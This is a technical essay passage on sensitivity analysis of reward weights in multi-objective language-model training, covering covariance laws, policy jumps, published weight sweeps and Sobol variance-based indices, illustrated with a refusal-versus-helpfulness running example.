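Two consequences of the formula can be used to check whether it applies to a real model. Setting $f = r_i$ gives a slope of $\mathrm{Var}(r_i)/\beta$, which is never negative, so raising a weight cannot lower the expected value of its own reward. Setting $f = r_j$ gives $\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)/\beta$, so each weight affects the other's expected reward at the same rate. In the running example at 50% refusal, a small increase in the harmlessness weight lowers expected helpfulness at a rate of 0.5 per unit, and a small increase in the helpfulness weight lowers expected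 harmlessness at the same rate. If a developer retrains with slightly different weights and finds that either rule is violated by more than a change of training seed would explain, the models are not at the closed-form optimum and the slopes are not a reliable guide to them.

### The same covariance during training

A related result describes how a policy moves during training while the weights stay fixed. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, consider one idealised training step that raises the total score $s$ while penalising divergence from the current policy. The step multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales, where $\eta$ is the step size. They prove that the expected value of reward $m$ then changes by

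$$\eta \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)\big] + O(\eta^2).$$

For a small enough step, an objective improves if its reward has a positive average covariance with the total score, and gets worse if the covariance is negative. Lu and Jiang call this the local covariance law. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per reward:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j \, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

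Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.2 and a covariance of −0.05 with conciseness. With both reward weights at 1, the weighted sum of these two values is 0.15, so accuracy improves. Raising the conciseness weight to 5 makes the sum −0.05, so accuracy declines even though its own weight hasn't changed. The covariances also change as the policy changes, so an objective can improve early in training and decline later even if the weights stay fixed.

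Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy with only two responses, as in the running example. With both weights at 1, refusing scores 1 point more in total than answering, so each step adds $\eta$ to the log-odds of refusal and expected helpfulness falls. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the model starts at 50%, it refuses 73% of the time after 10 steps and 98% after 40. In this idealised process, $T$ steps of size $\eta$ lead to the closed-form policy with $\beta = 1/(T\eta)$, so training for longer has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. The slope for the harmlessness weight is 0.39 after 10 steps and 0.14 after 40. An analyst should therefore measure every model after the same number of steps and expect the results to depend on that number.

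### Why one objective can decline while the total improves

Lu and Jiang also ran what they describe as the first systematic comparison of scalarisation algorithms for language models. Five of the nine algorithms they tested work on the rewards: fixed linear weights, a Lagrangian method, a smoothed worst-case objective, PAMA, and the dynamic weighting from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. The other four work on the gradients, the directions in which each reward would push the model's parameters. They used six datasets and nine open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the rewards are simple rules, and the only learned one is a toxicity classifier, so the results may not carry over exactly to reward models fitted to human preferences.

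The main experiments use MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with three rewards that are each 0 or 1. A response earns the accuracy reward if its final answer is correct, the clarity reward if it marks the answer and shows its steps, and the conciseness reward if it is shorter than the average response so far in training. Lu and Jiang define interference as a drop in one objective from its peak, by more than 15% of its range and more than a noise threshold, while another objective improves.

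One study trained three small models with each of the nine algorithms and with its own method. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that declined every time. Eighteen of those runs were on two models from the Qwen2.5 family. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only fixed linear weights caused interference. A rerun with GRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy, gave a similar pattern across models.

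Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone to test whether the decline came from combining objectives, since reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single reward. Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak and ended at 0.535. With all three rewards at equal weights, it fell by 0.141 and ended at 0.359. The model wrote about 505 tokens per response when trained on accuracy alone and about 113 when trained on all three rewards. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the competing rewards, and the shorter responses suggest that the model left out reasoning it needed.

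The local covariance law accounts for only some of these declines. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the total score on 42% of training prompts, and helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell from about 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance with the total score was almost never negative. On XSum, a news summarisation dataset, the reward for covering the reference summary had a negative covariance on only 2% of prompts, yet coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank to about four tokens.

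Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatches to the law being local, since it describes one update at a time, but that explanation seems incomplete. If every small step raised accuracy, a long series of them would raise it too. Something outside the first-order law must be responsible, such as the size of real steps, the fact that all responses share the same parameters, or a difference between training and test prompts. For a sensitivity analysis, covariances from a trained model give a first indication of a weight's effect with little compute, and an analyst should confirm important effects by retraining.

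The difference between models persists at larger sizes. On MATH-500 with dynamic weighting, accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B-Base fell from an early peak of 0.67 to 0.51, while on Qwen3-8B-Base it rose from 0.31 to 0.80. To explain this, Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which ties the steepness of an objective to its distance from the best achievable value:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \|\nabla V\|^2 \geq \mu \, (V_{\text{best}} - V)$$

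Here $V$ is the expected total score and $\nabla V$ is its gradient. If $\mu$ is positive, the gradient is zero only at the best value of $V$, so training cannot stall at a poor solution. Lu and Jiang derive an expression for $\mu$ that is larger when the model already gives the best response a high probability, when that response has a high total score, and when the gradients from its individual tokens reinforce one another. These properties differ between models. Where $\mu$ is small or negative, training may stall at responses that satisfy the easy rewards, for example at short, neatly laid out solutions with the wrong answer.

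This fits the results, but Lu and Jiang did not measure $\mu$ for any model because the token-level terms require too much computation. The evidence that interference depends on the model is much stronger than the evidence for why it does. The dependence matters to a developer who plans to study her weights on a cheaper model, because on Qwen3-1.7B-Base whether accuracy declined depended on the algorithm, while on the Qwen2.5 models it declined under almost all of them.

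### When the response is a jump

The slope formula assumes that a small change in a weight produces a small change in the policy. Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, this assumption can fail. In the running example with $w_h = 1$ and no penalty, the best policy always answers if $w_s$ is below 0.5 and always refuses if it is above. Moving $w_s$ from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the best achievable total score only from 1 to 1.02 but raises the refusal rate from 0% to 100%.

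*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves general versions of both halves of this example. The optimal value of an action is the total reward a model can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with future rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 at each step. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no optimal value changes by more than $\varepsilon/(1 - \gamma)$. The optimal policy has no such guarantee. When two actions tie for best, Xu constructs an arbitrarily small change in the rewards that makes one of them the only best action, and the policy switches to it. A policy that splits its probability equally among tied actions also jumps, because all its probability moves to one of them.

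Xu extends the proof to changes in the rewards when several are combined with fixed weights. The argument also applies to changing a weight, because raising $w_i$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta r_i$ to the score of each response. This breaks the tie if and only if reward $i$ gives the tied responses different scores.

Ties are likely when rewards are coarse. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, every correct solution gets the same score, whatever its length. Xu discusses a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that penalises a response by 0.0003 for each token by which it misses a requested length. If no other reward separates two correct solutions, any positive coefficient, however small, gives the higher score to the one closer to the requested length. Under an unpenalised objective, the step from zero to a tiny weight can therefore change the optimal policy more than a later tenfold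 increase. An analyst whose range of weights includes zero should treat dropping a reward as a separate case.

Entropy regularisation removes the jump. It adds a bonus of $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the probability of any set of actions then changes by at most

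$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1 - \gamma)}.$$

An entropy bonus makes the policy change continuously with the reward weights, but the policy then sometimes takes actions that score below the best. The KL penalty in preference training has the same effect, because it is equivalent to an entropy bonus of strength beta plus an extra reward for responses that the reference policy favours. The closed-form policy is therefore continuous in the weights whenever beta is above zero.

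However, a continuous response can still be steep. The largest slope in the running example is $0.5/\beta$, where the model refuses half the time. With a beta of 0.001, the value used in the *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* runs, that slope is 500 per unit of weight. Moving $w_s$ from 0.495 to 0.505 would raise the refusal rate from below 0.01% to above 99.99%. A developer could not tell this from a jump, and an analyst who tried weights 0.1 apart would see only the two extremes.

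The policy's average behavior over many prompts changes more gradually with the weight than its behavior on a single prompt. Different requests have different reward gaps, so the policy switches from answering to refusing at a different weight for each. If the switching points for 1,000 prompts are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the overall refusal rate climbs steadily across that interval, even though the policy switches abruptly on each prompt. The overall rate jumps only if many prompts switch at nearly the same weight. Such a jump is more likely in a narrow measure, such as the refusal rate on one type of borderline question, than in an average over a broad test set.

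### What Xu's experiment shows

Xu tested the theory on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The model trained on safety prompts, prompts about human values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each class. Xu compared a version trained with the original reward models to one trained on the same data in the same proportions but with a slightly modified safety reward model, and reports large differences on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks. A third version used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. It also performed quite differently from the first version.

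These results suggest that a developer can unintentionally change a model's behaviour noticeably, but they do not establish that the policy jumped. Xu does not say how much the safety reward model changed, so we cannot compare that change with the change in behaviour. To demonstrate a jump, one would need to make ever smaller changes to the reward and show that the change in behaviour did not shrink with them. The experiment also used one model per condition, so some of the difference could come from the training seed, and it did not vary a reward weight. Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

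The random seed, rather than the weight, could plausibly explain an apparent cliff in performance. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base three times on MATH-500 with the same equal weights, final accuracy averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.21. Two of those runs could have differed by more than most weight changes would produce. An analyst who sees a cliff should repeat the runs on both sides of it before attributing it to the weight.

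### Published sweeps

Published sweeps show how real models respond over wider ranges, although developers generally ran them to find good weights or to promote an alternative to fixed weights. Lu and Jiang report one on IFEval, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three seeds for each setting. Their helpfulness reward is a stand-in that grows with the number of words up to 150. The table lists the weights in the order helpfulness, instruction following, conciseness.

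| Weights | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |

The helpfulness score levels off as its weight rises, much as refusal does in the running example. Raising the weight from 0.33 to 0.45 added 0.24 to the score, but raising it again to 0.55 added only 0.04 because the score was already close to its maximum of 1.

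The conciseness score rose between the second row and the last, even though the weight on conciseness fell by a third. One likely reason is that the reward compares each response with the average length of the model's own training responses, so the standard changes as the model does. But the other two weights also changed, and four settings are too few to tell which of the three changes was responsible.

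A weight can also lose its effect entirely. Lu and Jiang's method raises a reward's weight whenever that reward's covariance with the training signal falls below a target. In a run on a safety dataset, it raised the harmlessness weight from 0.33 to 2.25, but harmlessness stayed at its starting value of 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement. On XSum, it raised the coverage weight from 0.33 to 1.57, but coverage still ended at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under fixed weights. The summarisation model had settled on summaries of about four tokens, and a higher coverage weight can do little if the model no longer samples summaries with good coverage. Raising the weight at the start of training might have worked where the gradual increase failed, so a full description of the change has to include when the weight was raised as well as its final value.

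*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an older sweep over a far wider range. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on a helpfulness reward minus $\nu$ times a learned harm score, with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with those of the starting model. At 0.01 and 0.5, training made the model more helpful but less harmless, and at 5, 10 and 100 it did the reverse. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues found that both improved the model less than their own method, which adjusts the weight during training to keep average harm below a set limit.

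Only a small part of the range in that sweep contains the trade-off, which matters for a sensitivity analysis. If an analyst assigned $\nu$ a uniform distribution from 0.01 to 100, about 95% of the probability would lie above 5, where the models already favoured harmlessness too heavily. A distribution uniform in the logarithm of $\nu$ would put 25% between 0.5 and 5, and roughly 43% below 0.5. Neither distribution describes the uncertainty a sensible developer would have about $\nu$ after seeing the results.

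Some weights need less care. In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, halving the length weight made little difference. But how much a weight can change without much effect can depend on other settings. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How (2026) adjust a robot's planned movements without retraining the model that generates them. They compare a fixed weighted sum of two costs with a rule that recalculates the weight at each step, so that reducing the less important cost does not increase the more important one. In a controlled test with a robot arm, both approaches reached similar best performance, but the fixed weight worked over a narrower range, and that range moved when the strength of the adjustments changed.

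Jia and How point out that a fixed weight can enforce a priority only if the sizes of the costs are known in advance. A delivery robot that should avoid lawns may accumulate a much larger lawn cost on a long route than on a short one, so a weight that keeps it off impassable kerbs on the short route may fail on the long one. Their experiments involve no preference training, so they are not direct evidence of how a language model would respond. Still, the closed form would lead us to expect the dependence they found to appear in training too, where the effect of a weight depends on its ratio to beta. A developer who finds a safe range for a weight at one beta should check it again before using a different beta.

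### What one-at-a-time changes miss

The usual sweep varies one weight at a time from a fixed baseline. It needs few training runs, and if a model behaves badly, the developer knows which change caused it. But it measures each weight's effect only with the others at their baseline values, and that effect can differ when the others change. In the running example with $w_s = 1$, the slope of the refusal rate with respect to $w_s$ is 0.39 when $w_h$ is 1 and 0.50 when $w_h$ is 2.

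The difference can be much larger when the baseline looks safe. Suppose a developer starts from $w_s = 3$ and $w_h = 1$, where the model refuses 99.3% of harmful requests. She wants to know what would change if the right harmlessness weight were 2, or the right helpfulness weight were 3.

| Refusal rate | $w_h = 1$ | $w_h = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_s = 3$ | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| $w_s = 2$ | 95.3% | 73.1% |

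Each change alone lowers the refusal rate by about 4 points, but making both lowers it by 26 points, rather than the roughly 8 she would get by adding the two effects. The model would then carry out 27% of harmful requests instead of the 9% she expected. The extra fall of about 18 points, which occurs only when both weights change, is an interaction.

Whether two weight changes interact depends on which output is measured. In log-odds, each change subtracts 2 and both together subtract 4, so there is no interaction. Using log-odds throughout would work for a single prompt with two responses, but users experience the rate, and the log-odds of the average rate over many prompts is not additive. Some interactions would also remain on any scale. For instance, if a model always picks the higher-scoring of two responses, changing either weight alone may leave its choice the same, while changing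 both reverses it.

One-at-a-time designs also leave more unexplored as the number of weights grows. If an analyst tests each weight at the top and bottom of its range while keeping the others in the middle, the region between her settings fills half the box of possible weights for two weights, a sixth for three, and less than 1% for five. The corners of the box, where several weights are wrong together, lie outside this region.

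An analyst can measure interactions between weights only by changing several weights in the same run, as variance-based methods do to separate interactions from individual effects. For the two weights in the table, this requires a fourth model in addition to the three in a one-at-a-time design, and that model refuses only 73% of harmful requests.

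## Variance-based indices for reward weights

When two models differ in every reward weight, it is hard to tell which weight caused a difference in their behaviour. Variance-based indices separate the effects of the weights by averaging over many models. An analyst chooses distributions for the weights, draws many combinations from them, and trains and measures a model for each. The index for a weight is the share of the variance in these measurements that fixing the weight would remove on average.

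### Dividing up the variance

Let $Y = f(w_1, \dots, w_k)$ be the output of interest, such as the refusal rate, for a model trained with $k$ independently drawn weights. For any one weight, the variance of $Y$ splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w_i]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid w_i)\big]$$

To picture this, sort the models into groups that share a value of $w_i$. The first term is the variance between the group averages, and the second is the average variance inside a group. The first-order index is the between-group part as a share of the whole:

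$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

If $S_i$ is 0.6, learning the right value of $w_i$ would remove 60% of the variance on average. Paruolo and colleagues applied the same formula to league tables, but here the inputs are the weights themselves.

Group averages conceal anything that depends on two weights at once. The full decomposition, which Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, set out for users of their statistical software, has a separate term for every combination of inputs:

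$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{1,2,\dots,k}$$

Here $V_i = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w_i])$, and $V_{ij}$ is what remains of $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w_i, w_j])$ after subtracting $V_i$ and $V_j$. That remainder is the interaction between the two weights. The number of terms is $2^k - 1$, which for ten weights is 1,023, so analysts rarely compute them all. They use the total index instead:

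$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid w_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The symbol $w_{\sim i}$ means every weight except $w_i$. The total index is the share of the variance that would be left, on average, if the analyst knew all the other weights. It equals $S_i$ plus every interaction that involves $w_i$, so the gap between the two indices measures how much of a weight's influence depends on the others. First-order indices add up to at most 1, while total indices add up to at least 1 because an interaction between two weights counts towards the total index of each.

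All this requires independent weights. If the weights are correlated, the terms no longer separate cleanly, and Shapley effects are the usual alternative.

### Four models worked by hand

In the running example, the log-odds of refusal are $2w_s - w_h$. Suppose the developer thinks each weight should be either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. This gives four possible models, whose refusal rates are in the table.

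| | $w_h = 0.5$ | $w_h = 1.5$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_s = 0.5$ | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| $w_s = 1.5$ | 0.924 | 0.818 | 0.871 |
| Average | 0.773 | 0.598 | 0.685 |

The variance of the four rates is 0.0433, a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The row averages, 0.500 and 0.871, each lie 0.185 from the overall mean, so their variance is 0.0344. Dividing this by the total variance gives a first-order index of 0.794 for the harmlessness weight. The column averages have a variance of 0.0077, which gives 0.178 for the helpfulness weight. The remaining 0.028 is the interaction between the two weights. Adding it to each first-order index gives total indices of 0.822 and 0.206.

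The two weights interact because raising the helpfulness weight $w_h$ lowers the refusal rate by 24 points when $w_s$ is 0.5 but by only 11 points when $w_s$ is 1.5. This is also why "on average" matters when reading the first-order index, since the uncertainty that remains after the developer learns $w_s$ depends on its value. If she learned that $w_s$ should be 1.5, her remaining doubt about $w_h$ would leave a standard deviation of 5 points in the refusal rate, compared with 12 points if she learned that $w_s$ should be 0.5.

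An interaction of 3% is small, but its share of the variance depends on the values the weights take. In one example, the harmlessness weight was 2 or 3 and the helpfulness weight was 1 or 3, and changing both lowered the refusal rate by 26 points instead of the 8 expected from adding their separate effects. If the four models are equally likely, the interaction accounts for 19% of the variance and each weight alone for 40%.

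### Why a jump creates an interaction

Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the best policy always refuses when $2w_s$ exceeds $w_h$ and always answers otherwise. Of the four models in the first table, three now always refuse, and the one with $w_s = 0.5$ and $w_h = 1.5$ always answers. The mean refusal rate is 0.75 and the variance is 0.1875. The row averages are 0.5 and 1, with a variance of 0.0625, so $w_s$ alone accounts for one third of the total variance. The column averages are 1 and 0.5, so the helpfulness weight $w_h$ alone also accounts for one third, and the interaction accounts for the rest. The total index for each weight is therefore two thirds.

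The helpfulness weight $w_h$ has gained a lot of influence, but only when $w_s$ is 0.5, where it fully determines the outcome. When $w_s$ is 1.5, refusing is favored so strongly that neither value of $w_h$ can reverse it. A jump makes the effect of one weight all or nothing, depending on the value of the other.

The change is gradual as the penalty weakens. The table shows the calculation repeated for the same four pairs of weights at different values of beta.

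| Beta | $w_s$ alone | $w_h$ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.806 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.794 | 0.178 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.191 | 0.134 |
| 0.1 | 0.339 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| No penalty | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At a beta of 0.1, the policy is continuous in the reward weights, but its indices are almost the same as those of a policy that jumps. Developers who train with a small beta can expect larger interactions, at least if training gets near the optimum and the output covers a narrow set of prompts.

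### Estimating the indices by swapping columns

Real weights have more than two possible values, so an analyst has to estimate the indices from a sample. The standard method is the pick-freeze estimator:

1. Draw $N$ random combinations of the $k$ weights and write them as the rows of a matrix $A$, with one column per weight. Draw another $N$ combinations for a second matrix, $B$.
2. For each weight $i$, copy $A$ and replace its column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$. Call the result $A_B^{(i)}$.
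3. Train and measure a model for every row of $A$, of $B$ and of the $k$ mixed matrices, which makes $N(k+2)$ models.
4. Compare the outputs row by row, using the two formulas below.

$$S_i \approx \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} f(B)_v \big[f(A_B^{(i)})_v - f(A)_v\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i \approx \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v} \big[f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\big]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The subscript $v$ is the row number. In the first formula, a row of $B$ and the matching row of $A_B^{(i)}$ share only the value of $w_i$. If $w_i$ matters, the two outputs tend to be high or low together, and their covariance is exactly $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w_i])$. Subtracting $f(A)_v$, which shares no weight with the row of $B$, removes the product of the means. In the second formula, the rows of $A$ and $A_B^{(i)}$ differ only in $w_i$, so any difference between their outputs comes from that weight.

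Suppose a row of $A$ in the running example is $w_s = 0.5$, $w_h = 1.5$ and the matching row of $B$ is $w_s = 1.5$, $w_h = 0.5$. The mixed row for the harmlessness weight is then $w_s = 1.5$, $w_h = 1.5$. The refusal rates for the $A$, $B$ and mixed rows are 0.378, 0.924 and 0.818. This row adds $0.924 \times (0.818 - 0.378) = 0.407$ to the first sum and half the squared difference, 0.097, to the second. Both are far above the true values of 0.034 and 0.036. But in half of all rows, $A$ and $B$ have the same harmlessness weight and contribute zero, and in some others the first product is negative. Averaging over all 16 equally likely pairs of rows and dividing by the exact variance gives 0.794 and 0.822, as before.

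Costa, Gadat and colleagues (2026) note in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* that the method's guarantees require outputs whose averages exist but place no condition on how smoothly those outputs vary. In principle, the method can therefore handle a policy that jumps as the reward weights change.

Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, compared eight estimators of the total index on randomly generated test functions with 3 to 100 inputs. They also randomised the sample size, the sampling method and the input distributions, so that the comparison would not favour an estimator that happened to suit one particular setup. The estimator above, due to Jansen, is a sensible default because it was among the most accurate both for estimating the indices and for ranking the inputs.

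The amount of computation required is a much harder problem. In a demonstration by Puy and colleagues with the *sensobol* software, eight inputs and an $N$ of 1,024 required 10,240 evaluations of a simple test function. The largest first-order index was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.85. A developer with five weights and an $N$ of 1,000 would have to train 7,000 models and might still get an interval that wide, so in practice the estimator needs a substitute for training that takes little compute.

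The formulas also rely on equal weights always producing equal outputs, but two training runs with the same weights can differ by seed. If the seed adds independent noise of variance $\tau^2$ to each measurement, half the squared difference between two runs increases by $\tau^2$ on average. A weight with no effect would then have a total index equal to the noise's share of the variance, instead of zero. The numerator of the first-order index remains unbiased because the noise in separate runs is uncorrelated, but it becomes less precise.

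### The answer depends on the range

On the log-odds scale, the running example is a plain sum, so each weight contributes its squared coefficient times its own variance to the total variance. When each weight is either 0.5 or 1.5, its variance is 0.25, and the contributions are $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ for harmlessness and $1 \times 0.25 = 0.25$ for helpfulness. The harmlessness weight therefore accounts for 0.80 of the total variance.

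Now suppose the developer narrows $w_s$ to either 0.9 or 1.1. Its contribution falls to $4 \times 0.01 = 0.04$, and its share to $0.04 / 0.29$, or 0.14. The policy responds to the weights as before, and only the developer's uncertainty has changed. The two weights would contribute equally if $w_s$ were either 0.75 or 1.25.

For the refusal rate, the same narrowing reduces the first-order index of $w_s$ from 0.79 to 0.13 and raises that of $w_h$ from 0.18 to 0.86. The second change could mislead a reader who saw it alone, because the variance due to the helpfulness weight grows only from 0.0077 to 0.0094. Its share rises mainly because most of the other variance disappears. The standard deviation of the refusal rate falls from 21 percentage points to 10. An analyst should report that standard deviation and the assumed ranges next to the indices.

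Sensitivity results also depend on the assumed inputs in fields with long experience of these methods. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied seven methods to three environmental models and found that the methods mostly agreed on which parameters mattered, but they called the choice of parameter ranges "an extremely crucial step". Paleari and Confalonieri (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, generated many plausible sets of input distributions for a model of rice growth, to imitate what analysts might have assumed if they had read different literature, and computed Sobol indices for each set. The two most important parameters swapped ranks in 22% of cases. They describe the rice model as having very low plasticity, so the rankings might well be less stable in a more responsive system.

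An analyst can test many assumptions without training more models. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, reweight the existing runs. If a value of $w_s$ is twice as likely as a developer first assumed, the models trained at that value count for twice as much in the averages. In the running example, suppose she raises the chance that $w_s$ is 0.5 from 50% to 90%. With the same four refusal rates, the first-order index of $w_s$ drops from 0.79 to 0.47 and that of $w_h$ rises to 0.51, so the ranking reverses.

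Hart and Gremaud search for the small change in the input distributions that would alter an index most. They suggest starting with a wide interval for each input, with more probability near the best guess. This is good advice for reward weights, because reweighting can narrow a range afterwards but cannot supply models at weights that nobody tried. Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier, since a few heavily weighted runs dominate the average. Hart and Gremaud recommend stopping when the standard deviation of the estimate has grown by 50%.

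### Which weight to settle and which to leave alone

A weight with a high first-order index is worth settling first, an approach sensitivity analysts call factor prioritisation. In the original version of the example, the developer would do best to work on the harmlessness weight, perhaps by asking experts for exchange rates, because settling it would remove 79% of the variance in the refusal rate on average. However, the index does not measure how difficult a weight is to settle. If the experts disagree about harmlessness on principle, and another survey would settle the helpfulness weight in a week, working on the helpfulness weight may be a better use of her time.

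If a weight's total index is near zero, a practitioner can fix it at any value in its range, which is known as factor fixing. *On Active Learning for Gaussian Process-based Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Chauhan, Ojeda-Tuz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from wind-tunnel experiments, where only 3 of 10 uncertain inputs contributed appreciably to the variance of the response, so the uncertainty in the other seven could practically be ignored.

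A first-order index near zero does not justify fixing an input at a constant value. Puy and colleagues show this with a population growth model in which the growth rate had a first-order index of 0.028 but a total index of 0.760. Nearly all its influence came from its interaction with the starting population, and this interaction accounted for 67% of the variance. An analyst using only first-order indices would have ranked the growth rate last of three inputs and perhaps fixed it. A reward weight could behave similarly if it mattered only near a jump in the output whose position depended on another weight.

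The estimator works because half the average squared change in $Y$ when $w_i$ is redrawn at random equals $T_i \, \mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Fixing the weight at a randomly chosen value therefore typically introduces an error of $\sqrt{2T_i}$ standard deviations of $Y$. If the refusal rate has a standard deviation of 20 points, even a total index of 0.01 gives a typical error of nearly 3 points. Whether that is small enough to justify fixing the weight depends on what the developer intends to promise about the model.

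Sampling error can also hide a small effect or imitate one. Puy and colleagues compare each index with that of a dummy input, which has no influence on the output, so any nonzero estimate of its index is error. In their eight-input demonstration, one input had a total index of 0.035, but they could not count it as influential because the dummy's index was higher. This check is less reassuring if a few models behave far worse than the rest. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) reports simulations of a truly zero index with very skewed outputs, where a handful of extreme values can dominate the variance estimates. In its most extreme case, the index estimates were still mildly skewed at 100,000 samples. Harmful compliance may well be skewed like this, near zero for most settings of the weights and much higher for a few.

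Both decisions apply to one output at a time. For the benign question used earlier, the log-odds of refusing are $w_s - 2w_h$, so the roles of the weights are exactly reversed. Over the same four settings, the helpfulness weight has a first-order index of 0.794 and the harmlessness weight 0.178. A developer who fixed or neglected a weight based only on harmful requests could be neglecting the one that most affects how often the model refuses ordinary questions. Because the indices are never negative, she can't use them to decide whether to raise or lower a weight. For that she needs a plot of the output against the weight, which she can draw from the same runs.

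### Variance is not harm

A developer worried about safety may object that variance is the wrong quantity to divide among the weights. Suppose the rate of harmful compliance is either 2% or 12%, with equal chance, depending on one weight. A second weight almost always has no effect, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a value that adds 30 points. The first weight contributes 25 squared points of variance and the second 0.9, or about 3% of the total. Yet only the second can push the rate above 25%. Variance also treats deviations above and below the mean alike, so a setting that makes the model unusually safe adds as much as one that makes it unsafe by the same margin.

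The objection is sound, and specialists share it. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) observe in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* that standard methods mostly describe the central part of the output's distribution, while safety engineers care about the tail.

Variance can also overstate the tail. In *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024), the output had a heavy tail that disappeared when wind speed was fixed, and the Sobol index attributed nearly all the uncertainty to wind. Three measures that compare whole distributions spread importance much more evenly across the inputs, and two of them ranked humidity above wind. Variance squares each outcome's distance from the mean, so large outcomes dominate it when they are common enough. It combines the size and frequency of an outcome by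 a fixed rule that is unrelated to how much anyone minds that outcome.

One reply is to change the output. The analyst picks a threshold $t$ for unacceptable behaviour and replaces $Y$ with an indicator that is 1 if $Y$ exceeds $t$ and 0 otherwise. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, give the resulting first-order index, called a target Sobol index:

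$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{P}(Y > t \mid w_i)\big)}{p_t(1 - p_t)}$$

Here $p_t$ is the overall probability of crossing the threshold. In the invented case with a threshold of 25%, crossing depends entirely on the second weight, so the target index is 1 for that weight and 0 for the first, which is the ranking a safety team would want.

The change is also large for the four models of the running example. Here, a model fails if it answers a harmful request more than half the time. Only the model with $w_s = 0.5$ and $w_h = 1.5$ fails, so $p_t$ is 0.25. The unpenalised policy also produced one exception in four, so the shares are again one third for each weight and one third for the interaction. The helpfulness weight's total index rises from 0.206 to 0.667 because a threshold introduces a jump even where the policy responds smoothly.

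A second approach, conditional sensitivity analysis, uses only the failing models to identify which weights determine how badly they fail. It suits a developer who considers some failure likely and wants to limit its severity.

These reliability-oriented indices depend on a threshold that somebody must choose, and they treat a model just above it the same as a catastrophic one. They can also fail to rank the weights when failure requires several of them to be wrong together. With five weights that each have two equally likely values, and failure at only one of the 32 combinations, every weight has a first-order index of 0.03 and a total index of 0.52. The equal indices are correct, since each weight is equally necessary for failure, but they give the analyst no reason to start with any particular weight.

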